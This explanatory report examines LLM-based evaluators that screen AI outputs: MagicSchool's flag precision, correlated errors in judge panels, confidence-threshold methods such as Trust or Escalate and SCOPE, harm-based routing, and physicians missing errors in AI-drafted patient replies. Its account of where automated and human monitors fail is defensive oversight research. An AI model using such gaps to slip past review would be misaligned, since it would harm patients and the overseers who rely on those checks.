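Before the changes, the 21 evaluators together produced 4,002 flags on the benchmark, and reviewers confirmed 24 of them. Afterwards, the evaluators produced 88 flags, and reviewers confirmed 43. Flag precision therefore rose from 0.6% to 49%, and confirmed false alarms fell by 99%, from 3,978 to 45.

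| Evaluator | Runs | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student safety | 3 | 1.41% | 0.24% |
| Excessive praise | 3 | 0.32% | 0.00% |
| Shallow explanation | 5 | 54.71% | 0.12% |
| Signs of AI writing | 4 | 43.71% | 0.04% |
| Mathematical errors | 5 | 0.32% | 0.40% |
| Text that breaks off | 1 | 0.52% | 0.56% |

The evaluators for shallow explanations and signs of AI writing produced 61% of the original flags. Most of the 99% reduction therefore comes from making a few subjective evaluators much less strict. Flags for student safety fell by a smaller proportion, from about 35 to 6.

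At least 30 of the 43 confirmed failures were malformed or broken-off texts, and about five were mathematical errors. That leaves about eight confirmed failures among the 28 flags for safety, facts, teaching value and needless refusals, a precision of roughly 29%. Another 20 flags, for incomplete replies, were false alarms according to the main text but real according to the caption of an appendix table. The four tone evaluators flagged nothing, so the benchmark cannot measure their precision.

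The number of confirmed failures rose although the replies were the same. The old evaluators had missed at least 19 of the 43, or the first review had dismissed them. That review relied partly on fixed rules, such as overruling a flag if its rationale contradicted its verdict, while people checked all 88 later flags by hand, so the two precision figures are not fully comparable. The team also chose its final configurations using the same benchmark it used to report the results.

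Precision in real traffic could be far below 49%. The benchmark produced 45 false alarms in 2,482 texts, or 1.8 per 100. At that rate, a million messages would produce about 18,000 false alarms. If only 500 of the million messages were real failures, precision would be under 3%. Ordinary messages should trigger fewer false alarms than the benchmark's difficult ones, but they probably contain fewer failures as well.

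All 21 evaluators now catch all their egregious cases. Eight had missed some before, and the mathematics evaluator had caught only 73%. Nine of the new rubrics are stricter about selected failures, which helps explain how the evaluators could catch more egregious cases while raising fewer flags. For an evaluator with only 12 cases, however, a perfect result is compatible with a true capture rate as low as 73.5%. The selection of cases also partly ensured the result, because for most evaluators the team kept a case only if several models had agreed that it was a failure.

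### Subtle failures in real traffic

Nobody knows how many failures the evaluators miss in real traffic. The egregious set excludes borderline cases, and reviewers checked only the benchmark texts that an evaluator had flagged. A reply that gives a distressed student one stock sentence of sympathy and then returns to the essay may be too mild a failure for the new rubrics to catch. An evaluator that reads one reply at a time also cannot detect a chatbot that praises weak work a little too much every day for a term.

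MagicSchool can reasonably defend an evaluator that misses some instances of a fault, because the system is meant to find faults in the product, and a recurring fault needs only one flag to reach an analyst. If a fault occurs 20 times and the evaluator has a 20% chance of catching it each time, the chance of at least one flag is about 99%.

That calculation assumes the evaluator's misses are independent. If it passes one slightly dismissive reply because its rubric treats the fault as minor, it will probably pass the other 19 for the same reason. Repeating a judgment, whether on similar texts or on the same one, helps less the more often the evaluator repeats its mistakes.

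### Why evaluators make the same mistakes

Repeated runs use the same model, rubric and text, so they tend to repeat the model's misunderstandings, as they did at Netflix. A panel of different models seems a better safeguard. MagicSchool considered one but judged the gain too small for the extra complexity. Its data suggest the idea deserved a larger test, since a second model rejected 94% of the old flags while repeated runs removed only about 40%. However, the two figures come from different sets of evaluators, and the second model may also have rejected real failures, so the comparison is weak evidence.

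Different models still share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg, 2025) reports a study of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. From the correlation between the models' errors, Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

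effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. At that correlation, adding a second model raises the result from 1 to 1.4, but adding the ninth raises it by only 0.04, and no number of models could raise it above 2.6.

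The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. A majority vote of equally accurate models with independent errors would have been right on about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A panel of different models that flags a text only when every model fails it could therefore still send analysts many false alarms.

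Changing the prompt's wording or the randomness setting made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason first made their errors slightly more alike. Mixing providers didn't solve the problem either, since the three most similar pairs, including Claude with Gemini, each combined models from different companies.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because a third of the pairs were among those people disagreed on most. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. On a separate test of choosing the better of two answers, it was worth 2.0. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may differ.

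### Discounting agreement between similar evaluators

If evaluators share mistakes, a program can give their agreement less weight. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends this in a post for Amazon Science. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, set out a method that learns the weights from the votes themselves, without expert labels. In its fullest form, it calculates:

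log-odds of a failure = b + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ cⱼₖJⱼJₖ

Jⱼ is 1 if evaluator j fails the text and 0 otherwise. The constant b reflects, among other things, how rare failures are, and aⱼ is the weight of evaluator j's vote. The last sum adjusts for pairs of evaluators that both fail the text. Suppose b is −3 and two evaluators have a weight of 2 each. If both fail a text and the program treats them as independent, the log-odds of a real failure are 1, or a 73% chance. If they often raise the same false alarms, the pair might have a weight of −1.5, which lowers the log-odds to −0.5 and the chance to 38%.

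With ten models as evaluators, the best version of the method was 91% accurate at judging whether a passage answers a question, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that treated the evaluators as independent. Accuracy rose from 69% to 79% on toxic comments and from 74% to 81% on errors in summaries. Kohli had less success with other ways of combining votes, which recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors unless they used unstable weights. Most of those methods ignored correlations between evaluators, which may explain the difference. Balasubramanian and colleagues' main comparison omits the best single evaluator, though in Kohli's study the best single evaluator often beat the whole panel.

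No weighting of evaluators' votes can find a failure that every evaluator passes, because the text gets the same votes as a good one. Such failures may be common when the judgment is open-ended. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, compared up to eight models with human reviewers on 1,404 machine-learning papers. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another person's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people, and missed 33–47% of the weaknesses people raised. None of six remedies, including a more varied choice of models, both made the models' judgments independent and improved the scores.

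### Looking for failures among the texts that pass

Someone at MagicSchool would have to read messages that the evaluators passed. Reading them at random is slow. If 500 messages in a million are failures, a sample of 1,000 will contain 0.5 failures on average. Even if the reader found none in that sample, the true rate could still be about 3,000 failures per million.

The list of texts with split verdicts should contain more failures. If it held 5,000 messages and 100 of them were real failures, an analyst who read 1,000 would find about 20. But the list includes only texts that failed the first run and passed a later one, so it misses any failure that passes the first run. Five of the evaluators use a single run and therefore produce no such list.

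MagicSchool could also write milder versions of its egregious failures and have teachers decide which ones should fail. That would measure recall on subtle faults without anyone reading thousands of ordinary messages, but only for faults that someone had thought of. For new kinds of failure, the company relies on reports from users. Teachers may well report a reply that breaks off, but they can easily overlook a small mistake in a fluent explanation.

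## Trust or Escalate: passing on uncertain judgments with a guaranteed error limit

MagicSchool's analysts read only the texts that an evaluator has failed, so they never see a mistaken pass. In selective evaluation, the evaluator instead passes or fails only the texts it is confident about and escalates the rest. The share of texts it decides is called its coverage. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose the confidence cut-off so that the error rate on the decided texts stays below a set limit.

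### What the guarantee promises

In their experiments, the evaluator compares two texts and picks the better one. Each verdict has a confidence score from 0 to 1 and counts only if the score reaches a threshold, λ. The user sets two numbers. The first, α, is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with humans. The second, δ, is the acceptable chance of ending up with a threshold that breaks this limit. The target is:

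P(verdict matches the human choice | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ allows for the chance that the calibration set, the sample of human-labelled texts used to choose the threshold, is unusually easy and makes the evaluator look better than it is. Suppose α and δ are both 0.10 and many companies each calibrate on their own sample. For at least 90% of those companies, accepted verdicts should match the human choice at least 90% of the time.

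The guarantee holds even if the evaluator and its confidence score are poor. A poor score lowers coverage, because the threshold must be higher to keep errors within the limit.

### Confidence from simulated annotators

The simplest confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its own verdict. On a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo's probabilities differed from its rate of agreement with people by 22 percentage points on average and were usually too high. Asking the model to state its confidence instead gave almost the same gap.

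Jung and colleagues instead prompt the model five times. Each time, they show it five examples of one real annotator's choices and ask it to predict what that annotator would choose in the current case. The confidence score is the average probability of the winning answer. If the five simulated annotators give answer A probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.73. When each text has only one human label, the prompts differ in their examples but do not represent individual people.

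With this score, the average gap fell from 22 points to 9.5 on the chatbot answers and from 20 to 4 on summaries of online posts. Simulating annotators accounts for only part of the gain. When the researchers put random labels on the examples, the gap on the chatbot answers still fell to 11 points, so most of that improvement came from averaging over varied prompts. Real labels mattered more on the summaries, where the gap was 8 points with random labels.

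### Choosing the threshold

For each possible threshold, the method counts the calibration texts above it, n, and the verdicts among them that disagree with the human choice, w. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate:

upper bound = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ w) ≥ δ

Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n verdicts if each has a chance R of being wrong. The bound is the highest true error rate that could plausibly produce as few disagreements as were observed.

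Suppose 200 calibration texts lie above a threshold and the evaluator's verdicts differ from the human verdicts on 16 of them, an observed error rate of 8%. If the true error rate R were 15%, 16 or fewer disagreements would occur only about 0.2% of the time. This probability rises as R falls and reaches 10% when R is 11.0%, which is the upper bound for δ = 0.10. For δ = 0.05, the upper bound is 11.9%. The threshold therefore meets a 15% error limit at either setting.

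A sample with 16 disagreements in 200 does not establish that an evaluator meets a 10% error limit at δ = 0.10. An evaluator with a true error rate of 10% would produce 16 or fewer disagreements about 21% of the time, so the sample doesn't rule that rate out. To meet the limit, the evaluator could have at most 14 disagreements.

Jung and colleagues test thresholds from the highest down and stop when one fails, because testing many and keeping the best would make it more likely that a bad threshold passes by chance. With their method, the search can select a threshold that breaks the error limit only if the highest such threshold passes its test by chance, and the probability of that is at most δ. The threshold in the example is therefore usable only if every higher one tested also passed.

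The search also has to start at a threshold with at least 15 texts above it. With only ten texts, the upper bound is 21% even if there are no disagreements, so the threshold would fail a 15% limit and end the search at once. The company should fix the starting threshold before looking at the errors.

### Trying cheaper models first

A cascade starts with a cheap model and passes a text to a stronger one only when the cheap model's confidence is too low. The word "escalate" in the paper's title refers to this step. If the last model's confidence is also too low, the text gets no verdict, and a company could then send it to an expert.

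Each model has its own threshold, calibrated on the texts that the earlier models passed on. The allowed probability that the guarantee fails, δ, is divided equally among the models. With three models and δ = 0.10, each has 0.033, which would raise the upper bound in the example from 11.0% to 12.4%. The cascade's overall error rate is a weighted average of the three models' rates, so it cannot exceed the limit unless at least one model's rate does.

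### Agreement and coverage in the experiments

Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo in that order, with δ = 0.10. They randomly split each dataset into calibration and test texts 1,000 times.

| Texts | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target | Accepted verdicts from GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
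| Chatbot Arena answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J, a test for evaluators | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

GPT-4-turbo never met these targets when it had to judge every text. When the researchers chose its threshold for the summaries from the observed error rate alone, without the binomial bound, coverage was similar, at 57.7%, but only 47.5% of the runs met the target.

Simulated annotators reduce the savings from using cheap models, because each one requires another model call. On Chatbot Arena, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With one prompt per model, it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

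The pairs the cascade left undecided were also harder for people. On average, 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on these pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs it decided. Sending the undecided pairs to an expert makes sense, though a single expert's answer may be less conclusive than it seems.

The main practical obstacle is the number of undecided texts. At the 90% target, the cascade left 44% of the summaries without a verdict, or about 443,000 in every million. A company that needs evaluators because of its volume could not have people read that many, so it would have to accept a looser limit or find a better evaluator. On Chatbot Arena, with an 80% target, the cascade reached a verdict in 79.1% of cases.

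The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with a cheap hosted service and sends uncertain cases to a stronger model. The service returns probabilities without written reasons. It came within two or three points of GPT-6 on most kinds of judgment, so its advantage was cost and speed.

The method also needs changes when there are more than two options. With many options, a model may spread its probability so thinly that low confidence no longer indicates a likely mistake. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) addresses this with a procedure that first narrows the options and then decides whether to pick one.

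### SCOPE: higher coverage for a weaker promise

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, changed both the confidence score and the rule for choosing a threshold. Their evaluator judges each pair in both orders, and the score uses the average probability, p, that the first text is better:

uncertainty = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

Suppose a model gives text A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first but only 35% when it comes second. The average is 65%, and the uncertainty is 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69. If the model gives A 95% in both orders, the uncertainty is 0.20. Averaging over both orders therefore produces a high uncertainty score when a model's high confidence is due only to the order.

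The rule for accepting a threshold simplifies to:

(w + 1) / n ≤ α

With 16 disagreements in 200 texts, the left side is 17/200, or 8.5%, so SCOPE would accept this threshold for a 10% limit, although the binomial bound rejects it. The results differ because SCOPE's limit applies to the average over many possible calibration sets, while Jung and colleagues' limit has to hold for at least 90% of them.

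The difference matters to a company that calibrates only once. In one test with a model trained for judging, SCOPE's error rate averaged 9.8% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the results were spread evenly around the average, the error rate exceeded 10% in nearly half of the splits. Some of that variation comes from the test samples, but a company with only one calibration set can't rely on the average.

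The proof also seems to have a gap. It assumes that a threshold performs as well, on average, on a new text as on the texts used to choose it, which may not be true of the largest threshold that passed a test. The experiments support the error limit better, since the average error stayed at or just below 10%.

On MT-Bench with a 10% error limit, SCOPE decided 25–54% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 17–23% for the method in *Trust or Escalate*. The comparison is biased towards SCOPE because Badshah and colleagues ran the older method with a vote count that could take only three values, whereas the original averages probabilities, and because SCOPE offers a weaker guarantee.

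In "Trust or Escalate", randomly flipping 5% of the calibration labels reduced coverage on MT-Bench from 55% to 15% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and flipping 10% reduced it to 2%. The error limit still held, because the noisy labels made the evaluator appear less accurate, which made the threshold stricter. Real disagreement between experts isn't random, but a company whose experts often contradict one another can expect little coverage at a strict limit. Coverage was also low on a safety dataset, where two smaller models could decide only 14% and 20% of pairs.

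### Searching the web before passing a text on

When an evaluator is uncertain because it lacks a fact, a search could help before a person has to step in. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested this on short factual answers in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. The evaluator first judges an answer from memory. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it receives three web search results and judges again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it leaves the answer for human review, which the researchers did not carry out.

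With a 20% error limit, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model decided 7% of the answers in one test set when it relied on memory and 82% when it used the search step. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the share rose from 5% to 74%.

Much of this gain seems to have come from the wording of the second prompt, although the researchers credit the search results. In a control test on HotpotQA, they used the second prompt but left the space for search results empty, and coverage was still 57%. Coverage was 7% when they simply asked the model to check its first verdict.

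The guarantee doesn't fully cover these figures either. The researchers searched many pairs of thresholds for the one with the highest coverage, which makes it more likely that the chosen pair met the error limit by chance. When they corrected for this, coverage fell from 82% to 5% on the first test set and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. The correction is very strict, and observed error rates stayed within the limit without it, but a company that wants the formal guarantee has to accept the lower coverage or choose the thresholds on separate data.

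Web pages also change after calibration. About three months later, the researchers repeated the searches on two test sets. Many results had changed, but the error rates stayed below their limits.

A search can correct an evaluator's mistake only if the system runs it. In one example, an evaluator accepted as correct the answer that Chad has a plain green flag, but search results pointed to Libya's former flag. The deployed system would search only if the model's probabilities showed enough uncertainty, regardless of how its written explanation sounded.

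### When another evaluator is worth asking

A company can also pass an uncertain text to more evaluators, but similar ones may repeat the same mistake, as MagicSchool's data suggested. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, decide which evaluators to call by using a labelled sample to measure what each one adds to those already chosen:

gain = prediction error without the new evaluator − prediction error with it

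An evaluator joins the panel if the gain from adding it, minus a penalty for its cost, is above a set threshold. An evaluator that helps only with a certain type of text becomes a specialist and judges only that type. Selection stops when no remaining evaluator passes the threshold.

On LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers, this method called an average of 3.5 evaluators per text and was right 73% of the time, compared with 67% for a simple combination of all seven. When the researchers added four exact copies of one evaluator, the method ignored them, while a vote weighted by each evaluator's reliability became much less accurate.

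Smaller panels weren't always better. The best method for combining all seven evaluators had a slightly lower prediction error on LLMBar, and full panels also did better on mathematics. The choice of specialists was also unstable, and the most common ones appeared in only five or six of ten random splits. Zhu and colleagues describe their stopping rule as a practical check, and it has no statistical guarantee like the one in *Trust or Escalate*.

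Evaluators on a panel can also agree on a wrong verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) gives each panel decision a risk score that also reflects how much the verdict changes when the input changes slightly. On five test sets, the score helped identify wrong verdicts that most evaluators agreed on.

### Which texts merit an expert label

Uncertainty has at least two sources. Experts may disagree about a text, or the evaluator may lack the information to predict their judgments. Collecting more expert labels reduces only the second kind. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two by treating the evaluator's prediction as equivalent to a certain number of expert labels.

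Suppose the evaluator's prediction counts as much as five expert labels, and it predicts that half of experts would fail each of two texts. The first text has no expert labels yet, and the second has five passes and five fails. Both estimates are 50%, so a rule based on total uncertainty treats the texts alike. But a new label is more useful on the first text, because one more fail would raise its estimate to 58%, while the same label would raise the second text's estimate to only 53%.

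Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, with GPT-5.6 as the evaluator. Ranking the pairs by the uncertainty that came from the evaluator's lack of knowledge, then sending the top tenth for labelling, removed 83% more error than ranking them by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well. The evaluator was roughly equally unfamiliar with all the pairs, so this test couldn't show whether the more complicated method does better when familiarity varies.

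A separate test, in which the model predicted the results of loaded dice from written descriptions, showed that stated confidence can be very misleading. The model reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, but only 15 when the description was informative enough for almost perfect predictions.

Lail's method suits a company that wants to improve its evaluator, but it is less suited to deciding which texts need a ruling before release. If experts are known to split evenly on whether a joke is acceptable, another label adds little information, but someone still has to decide whether to publish the joke.

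### What an error limit leaves out

The error limit in *Trust or Escalate* applies to the average over all accepted verdicts, so it can be met even when one type of question has a much higher error rate. Suppose a health service accepts 1,000 verdicts from its evaluator, 900 on routine questions and 100 on medicine doses. If 4% of the routine verdicts and 40% of the dose verdicts are wrong, the overall error rate is 7.6%, which is within a 10% limit.

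The service could set a separate threshold for dose questions. Statistical methods for such group guarantees already exist (*SHIFT-JEV*, 2026), but finding enough labelled texts is difficult. With δ = 0.10, even an evaluator that makes no mistakes needs 22 accepted calibration texts to meet a 10% limit, 230 for a 1% limit and about 2,300 for a 0.1% limit.

Another problem with pass/fail verdicts is that an evaluator can meet the error limit without catching any bad texts. If only 5% of texts are bad, an evaluator that passes everything meets a 10% limit with full coverage. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because every pair has a winner. A company that mainly wants to stop bad texts should instead set a minimum for failure recall. That requires a calibration set with plenty of failures, which MagicSchool found hard to collect from real traffic.

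The guarantee also assumes that future texts resemble the calibration set. In the health service example, if dose questions rise from 10% to 25% of the accepted texts, the overall error rate rises from 7.6% to 13%, even though the evaluator judges each type as accurately as before. *CS-WCP* (2026) proposes a method for handling such changes, but warns that this kind of guarantee doesn't establish that an evaluator is accurate or suitable for autonomous decisions.

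The effect of a change between the calibration and test texts depends on its direction. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another, and it still met its targets in over 90% of runs. Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE under a larger change, calibrating it on RewardBench, where the better answer is easier to spot, and testing it on Chatbot Arena. One model's error rate was 20%, against a limit of 10%. The model also accepted 98% of the pairs, so a company could not have detected the problem from its coverage. Calibrating on harder texts made SCOPE too cautious.

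"Human agreement" also means agreement with the people who labelled the calibration set. The chat data in *Trust or Escalate* reflect the preferences of ordinary users. A health service would need labels from its clinicians instead, since GPT-4 agreed with lay people more often than with dietitians.

### Routing by expected harm

The error limit counts every mistake equally. Misjudging a clumsy sentence about parking and missing a tenfold overdose each count as one disagreement, and an evaluator can be confident even when it misses the overdose. Raising the confidence threshold is a poor remedy because it sends many more harmless texts to experts and may still let the dangerous one through.

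A rule based on expected harm takes the consequences into account. A text that the evaluator has passed goes to an expert if:

p × H × r > C

Here p is the chance that the pass is wrong, H is the cost of the resulting harm, r is the share of these mistakes the expert would catch, and C is the cost of the review. The next table applies this rule to four invented replies from a health service, with a review cost of $5 and an expert who catches 80% of mistakes. The confidence rule sends a reply to an expert if p is above 10%, and the category rule does so if the reply mentions a medicine.

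| Reply passed by the evaluator | p | H | p × H × r | Confidence rule | Expected-harm rule | Category rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, with a slightly curt tone | 25% | $8 | $1.60 | Expert | Release | Release |
| Explanation of a bill | 12% | $100 | $9.60 | Expert | Expert | Release |
| Where to collect a repeat prescription | 3% | $40 | $0.96 | Release | Release | Expert |
| Dose of a painkiller for a child | 2% | $20,000 | $320 | Release | Expert | Expert |

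The confidence rule sends the parking reply to an expert and releases the dose reply without review. The expected-harm rule does the reverse. The category rule also sends the dose reply to an expert, but it sends the prescription reply needlessly and misses the bill reply.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that uses both the chance of error and operational constraints to decide what to send to human reviewers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* discusses how the confidence threshold relates to the consequences of errors.

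The expected-harm rule seems the best of the three in the table, but only because the table supplies the right values of p and H. For the dose reply, review is worthwhile unless the chance of a mistake is below about 0.03%. To show at δ = 0.10 that the evaluator was that reliable, the service would need about 7,400 accepted dose replies with no errors. An estimate of p that is ten times too low would hardly matter for the parking reply, but for the dose reply it could result in a child getting a wrong dose.

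Mandatory review is therefore the better rule for categories where a mistake could be serious and the service can't verify the evaluator's confidence. The rule doesn't depend on p, but the service has to recognise the category, and a question filed under parking may mention chest pain halfway through. The service should therefore require a review at even a weak sign of danger, and have experts read a random sample of the replies classified as harmless. Confidence is a reasonable way to decide which of those replies to check first.

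If the expert catches 80% of mistakes, the dose reply still carries an expected harm of $80 after review, 16 times the cost of the review. A second reviewer or a fixed text approved in advance could be worth the expense, especially if clinicians catch fewer than 80% of mistakes.

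## AI-drafted replies to patients: what clinicians catch when they review every text

The expected-harm rule for the health service's replies was based on an expert catching 80% of the mistakes in a text. When researchers tested 20 American physicians on drafted replies to patients, they caught about a third of the mistakes. At that rate, the reply about a child's painkiller would carry $267 of expected harm after review, instead of $80. Under the rule, the reply about a bill would then go out without review, because a $5 review would prevent only $4 of harm.

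### From the patient's message to the reply

Patients in many health systems can message their clinicians through an online portal. In April 2023, Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies to these messages. Many American health systems have since introduced the feature, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology.

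*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for drafting replies at a large Dutch hospital. A model sorts each message into one of four categories, such as medications or test results. GPT-4 then writes a draft using a prompt for that category and facts from the patient's chart. The clinician sees the draft next to the patient's message and starts from either the draft or a blank reply. Review is mandatory, so the software doesn't let the clinician send the draft immediately.

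In one example, the draft told a patient who had had norovirus to wait up to three weeks before sending a stool sample. The clinician recommended four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. A reader without medical knowledge would have had no reason to question the draft.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues published their simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 primary-care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 drafted replies to invented patients. Four drafts contained significant errors:

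- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four errors, and every other physician "sent" at least one faulty reply. Physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, which is low enough that only about 13 can have missed each of the other three errors. The physicians were therefore no better at catching a possible blood clot than a misspelling.

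Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per draft edited the reply but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of careful review would miss these failures.

After the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

With only 20 physicians, the estimates are imprecise. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 43% to 82%. Physicians may also take less care with invented patients than with their own, or more care when they know researchers are watching. The simulation is good evidence that review lets serious errors through. But all 20 physicians worked from drafts, so it can't show whether the drafts caused them to miss the ketoacidosis, since some might also have missed it when writing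 the reply themselves.

Newer models presumably write fewer faulty drafts, but Biro and Ratwani point out in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that people monitor an automated system less well as it becomes more reliable. Better drafts should still help, because if the number of errors halved, fewer would reach patients even if physicians missed all of them instead of two thirds.

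### How often clinicians use the drafts

Clinicians ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health workers in New York. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined drafts from Stanford. The next table compares the two with the Dutch hospital.

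| Place | Sample | Use of drafts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1,570 drafts | 8% used | Not reported |
| New York | 75 health workers | 19% used | Turnaround 7% shorter |
| Dutch hospital | 919 replies | 58% started from the draft; 25% kept more than a tenth of it | 153 seconds with a draft, 157 without |

In the Dutch data, the rate of use depends heavily on how use is defined. Clinicians opened the draft for more than half of their replies, but in most of those cases they discarded nearly all of its text.

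The difference of four seconds could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who kept more than a tenth of the draft spent less time writing than those who started from a blank reply (74 seconds against 88), but more time before they began (53 against 34). NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message in New York, but warns that the effort of reviewing drafts may offset it. The New York system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

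A larger study from 2026 found problems similar to those in the Dutch and New York data from 2023 and 2024. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations and of drafts by six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The researchers inferred extra editing from differences between the drafts and physicians' replies. They did not time physicians at work, a limitation that Patient Care Online (2026) points out.

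None of these studies counts the errors that reached patients, though the Stanford data come closest. An evaluator found 0.27 errors per draft in those clinicians used and 0.69 in those they didn't, so clinicians seem to pick the better drafts. They mostly avoided drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer. Some subtler faults, such as failing to send a patient for urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used.

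That last result fits the simulation, but it is fragile. The evaluator found only 36 errors in the used drafts, so a difference of about one percentage point amounts to at most one or two errors. The counts may also include errors that clinicians corrected before sending the drafts.

### Why physicians miss errors in a draft

Good writing can make a wrong answer harder to notice. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small study in which health professionals rated GPT-3.5's replies higher than doctors' for empathy and readability, but not significantly different in accuracy. A reader can reasonably take a clear, considerate reply from a colleague as a sign that the colleague thought about the patient, but a model writes just as clearly and considerately when its advice is wrong.

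Physicians also have little time to check more than the wording. Biro and Ratwani put the load in primary care at almost 50 patient messages a day. At the Dutch hospital, the 53 seconds before a clinician started editing included reading the patient's message, reading the draft and any check of the chart. That is enough time to notice a wrong name, but perhaps not to consider other causes of a child's vomiting.

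A draft also gives physicians an answer before they have formed their own. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In a 2024 experiment at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, reported by TechTarget, six radiation oncologists answered 100 invented patient questions. When they worked from GPT-4's drafts, their replies resembled the drafts and agreed more with one another. MHA Online's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors* quotes the researchers' conclusion that physicians may "adopt the assessment by the LLM" instead of using the model to phrase their own.

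Closer agreement is an improvement if the drafts are right, but it weakens the case for a second reviewer. If two physicians each missed two thirds of errors independently, both would miss 44% of them. If both start from the same draft, they will probably miss the same errors, much as similar evaluators do. A health service could have the second physician judge the urgency of the patient's message before seeing the draft, though that would use up any time the draft saves.

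Omissions are particularly hard to catch because the draft contains no wrong words to notice. Biro and Ratwani suggest that software could highlight critical passages, such as medicine names, for the physician to verify. This might have exposed the misspelt medicine, but it would not have helped in the blood clot case, because a program can't highlight a missing instruction to seek urgent care.

The simulation did not test these explanations separately, and several of them probably apply at once.

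### Warnings from an evaluator

An evaluator can read the patient's message and report what the draft leaves out. Chen and colleagues built one to screen drafts before clinicians see them, and tested it on past messages. It receives the patient's message, the draft, details from the health record and up to five similar messages with the replies that clinicians sent. It first checks whether the draft contains an error, then classifies it as one of 59 types.

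A physician reviewed 100 drafts, half of which the researchers had selected because an evaluator had flagged them. The physician found errors in 57, a share that the selection probably inflated, and the evaluator flagged 36. Even if every flag was right, the evaluator caught at most 63% of the faulty drafts. At least 21 of the 64 drafts it passed contained an error, so the lack of a warning is a poor reason to review a draft less carefully.

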